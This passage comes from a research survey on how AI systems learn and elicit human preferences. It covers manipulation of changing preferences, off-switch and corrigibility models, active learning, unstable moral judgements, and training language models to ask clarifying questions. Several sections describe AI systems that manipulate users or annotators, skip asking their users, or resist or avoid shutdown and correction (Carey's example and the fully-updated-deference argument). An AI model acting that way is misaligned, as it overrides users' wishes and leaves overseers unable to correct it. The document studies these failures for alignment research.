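Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for an AI that can change what its user wants. In their main example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into someone who enjoys them, and he rates each later one 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will change him in this way whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

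| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further |
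| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | May permit only inaction |

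Using the envelope that someone would have filled if nobody had switched the agent on is close to using the natural-shifts objective. For Marta, it would mean disregarding anything she worked out only because the assistant asked. Forbidding all influence would be no better, because Carroll and colleagues count as influence any change in how the person's evaluations develop, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. A question that helps Marta make up her mind therefore counts as much as one that pushes her towards the easy answer. They also show that the same equations can describe sinister or welcome influence, depending on the situation they are taken to represent, so a designer cannot determine which questions are legitimate from the mathematics alone.

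Ordinary RLHF resembles the final objective, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A model can therefore gain by persuading them through flattery, an air of authority or withheld information. Planning over more turns gives a model more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, although planning over too few can hide long-term harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. A developer who wants to reward a question for the answer it makes possible has to look at later turns, and may then also reward the model for changing what the user wants.

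Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences. They don't offer a rule that would let a machine do the same.

### Becoming certain of something false

An agent with no incentive to steer the answers can still reach the wrong conclusion if the truth is missing from the possibilities it considers. Suppose the assistant allows for only two views of inheritance, that shares should be equal or that they should follow need, but Marta thinks caregiving should count most. The assistant asks her about ten other families, and in each one the person who did the nursing is also short of money. She favours that person every time. If the assistant gives each of her answers a probability of 0.6 under the "need" view and 0.4 under the "equal" view, ten answers multiply the odds in favour of "need"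 by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Starting from even odds, it becomes 98% certain that she cares about need. It calculates that another question would be worth almost nothing, so it stops asking and gives the car to the brother in debt.

A wrong idea of what the person could have chosen has a similar effect. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they can't properly evaluate the cheaper packet. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. At the extreme, the robot updates towards the opposite of the person's true reward. An assistant that offers a choice of two answers could make the same mistake if the person would have preferred a third.

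Confidence also affects whether an agent accepts correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person approve it or switch the robot off. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This advantage shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty disappears. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain.

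*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which asking is only slightly better than acting. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her reply misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob would still value her reply as information, but deferring means doing what she says even when he thinks she is mistaken. Neth adds that some agents might refuse even free information, for example if they give extra weight to the worst outcome and fear that the information will mislead them.

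Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if the designers make a mistake. A system can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the system calculates the risky plan's value as 2 + 52*θ*. It then takes the risky plan whatever the human advises, because the plan looks better for either value of *θ*. In 5% of games this results in a payoff of −50, which makes the average payoff negative however the human plays. Adding an option to shut down doesn't help, because the system treats the instruction to shut down as evidence about *θ*, and no value of *θ* would make stopping the better choice.

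If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can recommend the safe plan and shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9. This still fails if the faulty system can bypass the button. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that has code people can verify, that the system has no incentive to remove, and that works even when much else is wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

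Carey also shows that a test of prediction can miss a serious fault. Under one proposed safeguard, the agent follows human orders for a while, checks how well it predicts them, and defers from then on if it predicts badly. Carey imagines a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action every time. Measuring accuracy on held-out judgements can miss faults in the same way. Marta's assistant could predict her decisions well in any number of families where the carer is also poor.

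### Does deference end when learning does?

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends the worry to an agent with no bug in the ordinary sense. An AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the correct function must be U₂ or U₃, with equal probability. Shutting down is better than pursuing a compromise *c* if

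½ U₂(c) + ½ U₃(c) < ½ U₂(v₂) + ½ U₃(v₃),

where *v₂* and *v₃* are what people would achieve on their own if U₂ or U₃ were correct. So far uncertainty favours deference. But the AI may have another option, which is to avoid being shut down, learn from people which function is correct, and then pursue it. Questions would then be the means by which the AI stopped needing the people it asked. If its method of learning leads to the wrong values, it will end up resisting correction, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist already.

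Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. It illustrates the danger with an exaggerated example, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI could keep asking good questions about colour without ever questioning the plan itself.

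Defenders of assistance games reply that the trouble comes from the wrong set of hypotheses, not from uncertainty. If the AI gives the true values some probability and its beliefs are well calibrated, they argue, it should refuse to shut down only when refusing really is better for people. It should also stay somewhat uncertain, since it will never have all the evidence. Critics answer that a starting belief that reliably leads to the right values would already solve value learning, and that people want a working off switch because they may not have such a starting belief. A more modest defence is that real systems may stay far from having learned everything, so uncertainty would be a useful stopgap while researchers improve their models of human error. That seems reasonable for today's assistants, but it makes an AI's deference depend on how much it has left to learn.

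According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related condition: an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn from that source, and only then decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI knows things that the human doesn't, and under the best strategy it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Adding a limited message channel never lowers the payoff the two can expect, but it can make the AI defer less often.

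### Corrigible assistance in a single move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) shows how a robot can avoid one kind of stubbornness. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place, one each. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants A puts a block at the side. An ordinary robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, and this move would also be a sensible start on B. If the robot's initial probability for A was *b*, it can now be at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With *b* = 0.2 that is one third, so the robot builds B. The person cannot prevent this as long as *b* is below one third.

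Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. After one move the robot is certain of A, whatever positive probability it first gave A. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies in any "action-separable" game, where each goal has its own moves that signal it and the person loses nothing by signalling. Computing the strategies is no harder than if the robot already knew the goal.

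They call the robot corrigible because the person can always steer it to the goal they want. But this requires the person to be close to perfectly rational, and the goal to be on a list that the person and the robot share, along with its starting probability. If the person wants a shape that is not on the list, no move will convey it. The method corrects a robot that gives the true goal too little probability. It doesn't answer Carey or the argument about fully updated deference, where the robot has left out the true goal or represented it wrongly.

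Expecting people to signal their goals may even make it easier for a robot to become falsely certain. Someone who wants B might well place the first block at the side without thinking about signalling, and the robot would then be sure they wanted A. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot which expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching always does worse than a robot which makes the opposite mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. They checked their results by calculation in the block-building example, without human participants, so it remains unknown how often people would accidentally send the wrong signal.

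## Choosing which cases an overseer should judge

An assistant can also learn about Marta's values without asking her to put them into words. It can describe two siblings in some other family and ask which should have first choice of a parent's belongings. When she picks one, the assistant refits its reward model to all her answers so far and chooses another pair of siblings. Researchers call it active learning when the learner chooses which examples a person judges instead of drawing them at random.

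Many cases picked at random would waste the person's time. If nearly everyone would favour the same sibling, the model learns little about Marta in particular from her answer. Well-chosen cases should let the model predict her held-out judgements after fewer answers.

### Picking a case by disagreement

Suppose the assistant has fitted four models to Marta's first few answers, and all four fit equally well. Two of them put most weight on who nursed the parent, and the other two on who needs the money. The table shows the probability each model assigns to Marta favouring the first sibling in three new cases.

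| Case | Predictions of the four models | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carer in debt, against a sibling with neither claim | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two siblings with equal claims | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A carer, against a sibling in debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The simplest way to use several models is to pick the case on which their predictions vary most, which here is the carer against the sibling in debt. Bayesian active learning arrives at the same case by calculating the information gain:

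I(x) = H( mean of p_i(x) ) − mean of H( p_i(x) ).

Here *p_i(x)* is model *i*'s prediction for case *x*, and *H* is again entropy, now of Marta's answer. When the two claims are equal, every model gives each answer a probability of one half, so her answer can't favour one model over another. In the case of the carer and the sibling in debt, the average prediction is also one half, but each model gives one of the answers a high probability. If Marta picks the carer, the assistant's total probability for the two models that emphasise nursing rises from 50% to 90%.

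A learner with a single model can pick the case closest to that model's dividing line, where it gives both siblings about the same chance. This is easier to compute, but if the model predicts one half in both of the last two cases, its predictions don't show which one is worth asking about.

Marta's earlier assistant might have learned more from one question that compared a carer with a sibling in debt than from the ten it asked about carers short of money.

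### From video clips to invented dilemmas

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used disagreement between reward models to choose what people should judge. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, and showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. Several reward models, each trained on a different random sample of these answers, predicted the outcome of many possible comparisons, and the system showed people the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

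With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, taught one robot to do backflips. But when Christiano and colleagues tested the method with artificial answers based on the true reward, choosing comparisons by disagreement led to worse performance in some tasks than choosing them at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and said that ideally they would choose by the value of information. Like information gain, disagreement doesn't measure whether the answer would change what the agent does.

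The timing of the questions mattered, and so did the amount of behaviour each one showed. When the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. When people compared single frames instead of clips, they needed significantly more comparisons to teach the same thing.

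A learner that asks only about things it has done may never encounter the most informative cases. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. Suppose that in training, one track is usually empty or the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. In those cases, someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who thinks it wrong to divert harm onto a bystander will give the same answers. Their answers will differ only in the rare case where the trolley is heading for the larger group and there are also a few people on the other track.

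Their method, ReQueST, invents such cases. It first learns how the environment behaves, then uses that knowledge to construct hypothetical sequences of events, which the user labels step by step as good, unsafe or neutral. Calculating the value of information exactly would mean working out how the agent would behave after every possible answer, which is impractical. ReQueST instead looks for four kinds of sequence:

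- those on which several reward models disagree;
- those the reward model scores highly, in case the score is a mistake that the agent would exploit;
- those it scores very low, to check that it has understood what is unsafe;
- those unlike anything the user has labelled before.

In a navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that showed users only what the agent had done never learned to detect the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that the agent would rarely come near the trap during training, which means this comparison mostly confirms that the method works as intended. A fairer test compared ReQueST with random draws from the same generator of hypothetical cases. ReQueST needed fewer labels to classify handwritten digits and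 to learn the navigation task, and it did significantly better in a car-racing game.

A person may not understand a bizarre invented case, and tests with simulated users can't reveal this problem because a simulated user can label any state. ReQueST has a setting that controls how realistic its cases must be. Unrealistic cases were essential in the navigation task, but in the car-racing game ReQueST worked best when every case was physically possible. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later used ReQueST with human feedback and reduced unsafe behaviour during training by an order of magnitude compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that people can teach a system about danger without letting it cause any, but it doesn't show how much choosing the questions well contributed.

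*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared random selection with selection by disagreement in a small test using labels from real people, but the results were inconclusive. Six people each labelled 100 comparisons of movements through a maze. Models trained on 15 random comparisons from one person slightly outperformed models trained on 15 chosen by disagreement. When the researchers pooled all 600 comparisons, choosing by disagreement did slightly better. They suggest that choosing well matters more when there are more cases to choose from. This seems plausible, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an informative case like the trolley problem.

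### Active selection for language models

For language models, the cases are usually pairs of replies to the same prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) alone compares eight ways to choose them, including random choice. Recent results conflict.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a new rule for choosing which pairs to label, with a mathematical guarantee on how many labels it needs. In experiments that measured the reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in best-of-N sampling, the paper's methods consistently improved on existing ones. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

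*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing comparisons with a selection rule had little or no benefit over choosing them at random in online direct preference optimization. This method trains a language model on preferences between replies it generates during training, without a separate reward model. The researchers think a selection rule can add little because these replies already provide many useful comparisons and pretraining has given the model strong expectations about what people prefer. They tested only one rule, on two datasets, with models of at most 7 billion parameters. Much larger models may benefit even less or behave differently.

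These findings can both be right, because a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. There is some evidence that active selection improves reward models, but much less evidence that it improves the language models trained with them.

Work outside language models also suggests modest gains from selecting cases by uncertainty. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated agents on feedback from people or systems with different priorities, compared random choice with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. Picking uncertain pairs helped a little, but random choice achieved most of the possible reward without the extra computation. The amount of behaviour each question covered made a significant difference, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with clips.

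Developers can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select annotators for their expertise, or select the conversation and the annotator together. The review cautions that many selection rules rely on simplified, local approximations of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

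### Simulated people with unsettled morals

Most of these methods assume that the person has settled preferences, that the model can represent them, and that answers contain little noise. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that moral judgements often violate all three assumptions. They simulated what happens when each one fails.

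The simulations are modeled on studies in which people decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one comparison, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A has three elderly dependents and has waited five years, while patient B has no dependents, has waited one year, and would be able to work 30 hours a week, compared with 10 for A. A simulated person gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, adds up the weighted features for each patient, and picks the patient with the higher total.

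Keswani and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next pair. A boundary method took the pair closest to the dividing line of a linear model fitted to the answers so far. A Bayesian method took the pair with the highest information gain. Both selected from 1,000 candidates at each step. The third method drew a pair at random. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features. The researchers then measured how many of the person's choices the learned model predicted correctly in 1,000 held-out comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated people.

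When preferences were stable, linear and free of noise, both active methods beat random choice in every test. The table shows what happened otherwise.

| Simulated person | Where active choice won | Where it tied or lost |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 answers, considers only the feature that mattered most | With 5 features, the Bayesian method overtook random choice within 10 more questions | With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both methods were level with random choice or behind it for the remaining questions |
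| Switches to entirely new weights | With 5 features, the Bayesian method was ahead within 20 questions of the switch | With 10 features, both methods were level or behind |
| Follows if-then rules instead of adding up weights | With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 questions | With few features, both methods were level or behind |
| Lets the weight of one feature depend on another | With few such interactions, both methods could be ahead after 30 questions | With many interactions, they were about level |
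| Considers facts the model can't see | With few missing facts, the methods kept an advantage | The advantage shrank as more facts were missing |
| Makes errors when two patients are close | The Bayesian method won even with heavy noise, and was ahead after 20 questions at one high noise level | The boundary method fell to the level of random choice under heavy noise |
| Has weights that vary from one question to the next | Almost nowhere | Both methods were level with random choice at almost every noise level |

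After a person changes their mind, all three methods fit their models to answers that no longer apply. The active methods lose because they also use those answers to decide what to ask next. If Marta stops caring about debt after 20 questions, an active learner may keep asking about fine distinctions between debts. It would eventually recover, but active learning is meant to need few questions.

The kind of noise in a person's answers also matters. Someone may consistently give dependents twice as much weight as waiting time and still make mistakes when two patients come out nearly equal. The Bayesian method could handle these mistakes. But if the person gives dependents twice as much weight in one question and half as much in the next, there is less of a fixed pattern to find, and choosing the questions carefully brought almost no benefit.

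Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving less weight to early answers or allowing for more complicated models. To choose among them, a designer has to know which problem to expect. Giving less weight to early answers is sensible if people are still making up their minds at the start, but harmful if they tire towards the end.

### How often people change their answers

The simulations draw on a study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for up to ten days over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The main study analysed responses from 52 people, and a smaller one analysed responses from 19. For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person went against their own majority choice.

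When the right choice seemed clear, people in the main study gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided participants, they went against their usual choice in 12% to 14% of answers. This measure makes people look somewhat more consistent than they are. Someone who goes against their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Individuals also varied widely, from perfect consistency on a pair to an even split, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

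Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. For the divisive pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Their answers were least stable when their own weights scored the two patients about equally. This is a problem for active learning because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but a single answer is least reliable in those cases.

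The researchers also fitted a separate model to each day's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In the main study, models of the same person from different days agreed 79.6% of the time on average, hardly more than the 73.4% agreement between models of different people. Models fitted to a perfectly consistent artificial rule agreed 88.6% of the time, so imperfect fitting explains some but not all of the disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide. That may be part of the explanation, but errors on close calls would also make the daily models differ. The distinction matters because, in the simulations, the Bayesian method worked well despite such errors but gave almost no improvement when the weights themselves kept shifting.

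*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study, which analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often in harder cases. The researchers trained models on each person's answers and tested them on that person's held-out judgements. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent ways of deciding were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. For the unstable group, predictions also got worse as time passed after training, for three of the four sessions used for training.

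### What a simulated person leaves out

In a simulation, the experimenter writes down the person's weights, so there is always a correct answer to score the model against. If the simulated person changes their mind, the new weights become the correct ones. With real people, it may be unclear which answers should count. In the 2025 study, people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, a milder form of the change in which a simulated person keeps only one feature. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A model should learn from the earlier answers in the first case and from the later ones in the second, but the participants' choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

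The 2024 simulations also fix in advance when the simulated person will change, regardless of how the questions are chosen. A real person who faces one close call after another may tire sooner, or think harder about what matters, than someone who also gets easy cases. The kidney studies can't show whether this happens, because they drew their cases at random, apart from the repeated pairs and attention checks. Testing it would require an experiment that gave some people chosen cases and others random ones. The participants in the kidney studies were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors or patients might answer differently.

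Real people can also do things that the simulated people in these experiments could not. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, some participants said they needed more information before they could make a firm judgement. Others had no clear strategy, or changed their opinion about a feature while reasoning about it. Two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A model that had perfectly learned their earlier choices would then have made wrong predictions. The interviewer would have discovered why by asking for reasons, which participants don't give when they only choose between two patients.

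## Training language models on conversations ranked by their outcome

An interviewer who asks for reasons has to make up the questions as the conversation goes along. To train a language model to do the same, developers need a way to tell good questions from bad ones, and annotators who see only the next reply can't provide it. Since 2024 several research groups have dealt with this in much the same way. They let the conversation run on, check how well it ends, and train the model on the questions that led to the best ending. The usual steps are these:

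1. The developers take a request and hide something about the person making it, such as their tastes or which of several meanings they intend.
2. The model writes several questions it could ask, or holds several separate conversations.
3. Someone who knows the hidden information answers. This is nearly always a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person.
4. The developers score each conversation by how well it prepares the model to give the person what they wanted.
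5. They train the model to make the questions from the best conversation more likely and, in some versions, those from worse conversations less likely.

Suppose the hidden information is that Marta thinks caregiving should count most. If the model asks how many rooms there are to clear, her answer is irrelevant to the division, so the model proposes equal shares and the question scores 0. If it instead asks whether anyone looked after her father, she mentions her brother, the model proposes that he choose first, and the question scores 1. Training then makes the model more likely to ask the second question.

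The difference between the score after a question and the score for answering at once is an estimate of the value of information. REVOIR makes such estimates at every turn of a live conversation. In this method, developers make them during training, and the finished model asks questions without calculating them. The model learns to ask about the kinds of information that developers hid during training, so practice on film release dates teaches it little about which questions to ask about inheritance.

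### Imitating people who ask

*Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) tried to apply the idea of an assistance game to GPT-3, but didn't rank questions. It started from AmbigQA, a collection of vague questions with an answer for each possible reading. Human labellers wrote a clarifying question for each of 611 vague questions, then replied to it once for each reading, as someone who meant that reading would. For "How old is Harry Potter?", the instructions suggested asking whether the person meant the character, the actor, the book or the movie.

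This produced 1,771 short conversations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them and on 12,311 clear questions with direct answers, so that one model learned both to answer and to ask clarifying questions. On vague questions, the model gave exactly the right answer 16.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a version that couldn't ask. On clear questions, both scored about 24%.

The model seldom asked about clear questions, but it failed to ask about 44.6% of the vague ones. Forcing it to ask every time raised its accuracy on vague questions only to 16.6%. To balance the data, the researchers also trained a version with just 611 direct answers. This version failed to ask about only 7.1% of vague questions, but its accuracy on them fell to 13.1%, lower than the model that never asked. The drop may be because it had seen far fewer answers in training, but asking more often clearly wasn't enough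 to make the model accurate on vague questions.

A copy of GPT-3 trained on the labellers' replies simulated the person in these tests, and the researchers suspected that it did so poorly. When they forced the model being tested to ask for clarification of questions that were already clear, its accuracy fell from 24.2% to 20.5%.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues had a safety reason for choosing imitation. With imitation, designers don't have to specify the starting beliefs and the model of human behaviour that an assistance game needs. But the responsibility then falls on the human assistants, and the model will copy any bias in how they ask questions. As a next step, the researchers suggested training a reward model to rank how well an assistant elicits and satisfies people's preferences.

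### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, March 2024) replaced the human examples with the model's own best conversations. It uses three language models. The questioner, Mistral-7B, is the model being trained and receives only the request. The role-player, the larger Mixtral-8x7B, receives a written persona and answers as that person would. The oracle, GPT-4, receives both the persona and the request and writes the reply an ideal assistant would give.

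The researchers combined everyday requests from an open dataset with personas written by GPT-4. Two training sets each paired 250 requests with 50 personas, and a test set paired 50 requests with 10 personas, for a total of 25,500 combinations. In one of them, an astrophysicist called Zara, who works in the Andes and likes to sail, wants to know how to prepare for a job interview. For each combination in a training set, one round of training goes as follows:

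1. The questioner holds ten conversations with the role-player, each containing one to three questions.
2. The original, untrained questioner calculates how probable the oracle's reply is after each conversation.
3. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the oracle's reply most probable.
4. The latest version of the questioner writes its own reply to the request, based on that conversation.
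5. The researchers fine-tune the original questioner on the chosen questions and on this reply. They leave the role-player's answers out of the training target, so that the model doesn't learn to talk like a user.

The score in the second step is

score(s) = log p₀(g | t, s),

where *t* is the request, *s* is the conversation, *g* is the oracle's reply and *p₀* is the probability according to the untrained model. If Zara has mentioned sailing, a reply that brings up sailing becomes more probable.

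The oracle's reply to Zara compares finding a calming routine before the interview to sailing, and it also mentions the mysterious letters she has been receiving. The researchers told GPT-4 to leave out irrelevant facts, but this score still rewards the questioner for discovering a hobby that the oracle used only for a comparison. A reply full of such details may please Zara without giving her better advice.

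After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's in 72% of test cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. The rate was 65% with Mistral-7B playing the person and peaked at 62% with Gemma-7B, another small model, in that role. GPT-4 also wrote the personas and the ideal replies, so its standard of good personalization affected both training and testing. An exploratory run with Llama 3 8B in all three roles reached 65% after one round, so the oracle may not need to be much stronger than the questioner.

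Better questions seem to account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the original model wrote two replies, one after the trained model's questions and one after its own. The trained model's questions led to the preferred reply 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the original model hadn't learned to use people's answers. Much of the 72% therefore probably came from learning to use them.

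Training on questions alone made the model lose its ability to answer. When it should have advised Zara, it asked her how she planned to bring sailing into the interview. Including the model's own replies in the training prevented this. Including the oracle's replies instead taught the model to invent facts, because those replies contain facts that the conversation never revealed. For example, the model told Zara to rehearse with her pet python, Nimbus.

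STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask, but not whether to ask or when to stop. Training on its own replies kept the model able to answer, but the researchers controlled when it did so. They prompted it to ask questions, even threatening a $2,000 charge if it answered instead, and repeated the user's original request when they wanted a final reply.

*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) built on this method by also training the model to avoid the worst of the ten conversations. The resulting model beat the untrained one 83% of the time, compared with 74% for STaR-GATE in Dou and Liu's own run. The judge, GPT-4, was shown the two replies in both orders, and these figures are averages over the two. STaR-GATE's replies won 82% of comparisons in one order and 66% in the other. Dou and Liu also found that with further training, the conversations kept making the ideal reply more probable but the model's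 actual replies no longer steadily improved, so a question can evidently score higher without helping the person more.

### Scoring questions by the final answer

In October 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi implemented their proposal to rank replies by what happens later in the conversation. They call the resulting rankings double-turn preferences. They used short factual questions, mostly real search queries, for which annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers.

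For each query, the researchers created one simulated user per answer. The model wrote six candidate questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each question in line with the answer it wanted, and another model then gave its final answer. A question's score is the share of users who ended up with the right one:

score(q) = (1/k) Σ_i EM(ŷ_i, y_i).

Here *k* is the number of users, *y_i* is the answer that user *i* wanted, and *ŷ_i* is the answer they got. *EM* (exact match) is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets a score the same way and wins ties.

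In the football example, answering about American football without asking scores 0.6. Asking which game the person means scores 1 if the model then answers all ten people correctly. But if the model knows only about American football, asking also scores 0.6, and the method prefers the direct answer in a tie. The method therefore rewards a question only when the model can use the reply to answer more people correctly.

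The scores determine which response in each pair is preferred, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on the pairs. For a query *x*, a preferred response *y₁* and a rejected one *y₂*, it minimises

L = −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here *π* is the model being trained and *π₀* is the model before training. The two start out identical, so the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were under *π₀*. The constant *β* controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour.

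The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gave.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating GPT-4's questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
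| Always asks, ranked by the probability of the right answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on people's judgements of single replies, helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. This supports the idea that such judgements are a poor guide to which questions are useful. Ranking by probability, as STaR-GATE does, worked less well than checking the final answers, though the gap was small for Llama 3. But checking for an exact match is possible only when the right answer is a name or a date, so Marta's letter to her brothers would need another kind of score.

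Asking clarifying questions also improved Llama 2's performance on unambiguous questions, which is odd because each had a single accepted answer. Its F1 on them rose from 25.4 when it answered at once to 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that clarifying questions help a model find correct answers in general. The simulated users may also have given it hints, because GPT-4 played them and could see the answer each one wanted. The researchers rejected any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still narrow down the possibilities. For example, a simulated user could say whether the actor who played Santa in a film was English, which a person asking who played Santa usually wouldn't know.

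The versions that chose whether to ask did better than those that always answered at once, but much worse than those that always asked. Llama 2 answered 44% of the questions directly. Its choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected if it had picked the same share of questions at random. A separate model trained to predict when a clarifying question was worth asking agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, but led to a slightly lower F1 (23.9 versus 24.3).

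This isn't necessarily a failure, because the training rewards asking when it helps, whether or not a human would call the user's question ambiguous. The model was better at recognising when a question was unambiguous and it already had the right answer. Even so, choosing at random when to ask gave an F1 of 23.4, so the model's timing added less than a point. The method taught the model to ask better questions, but little about when to ask them.

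### Contrasting a question with an answer

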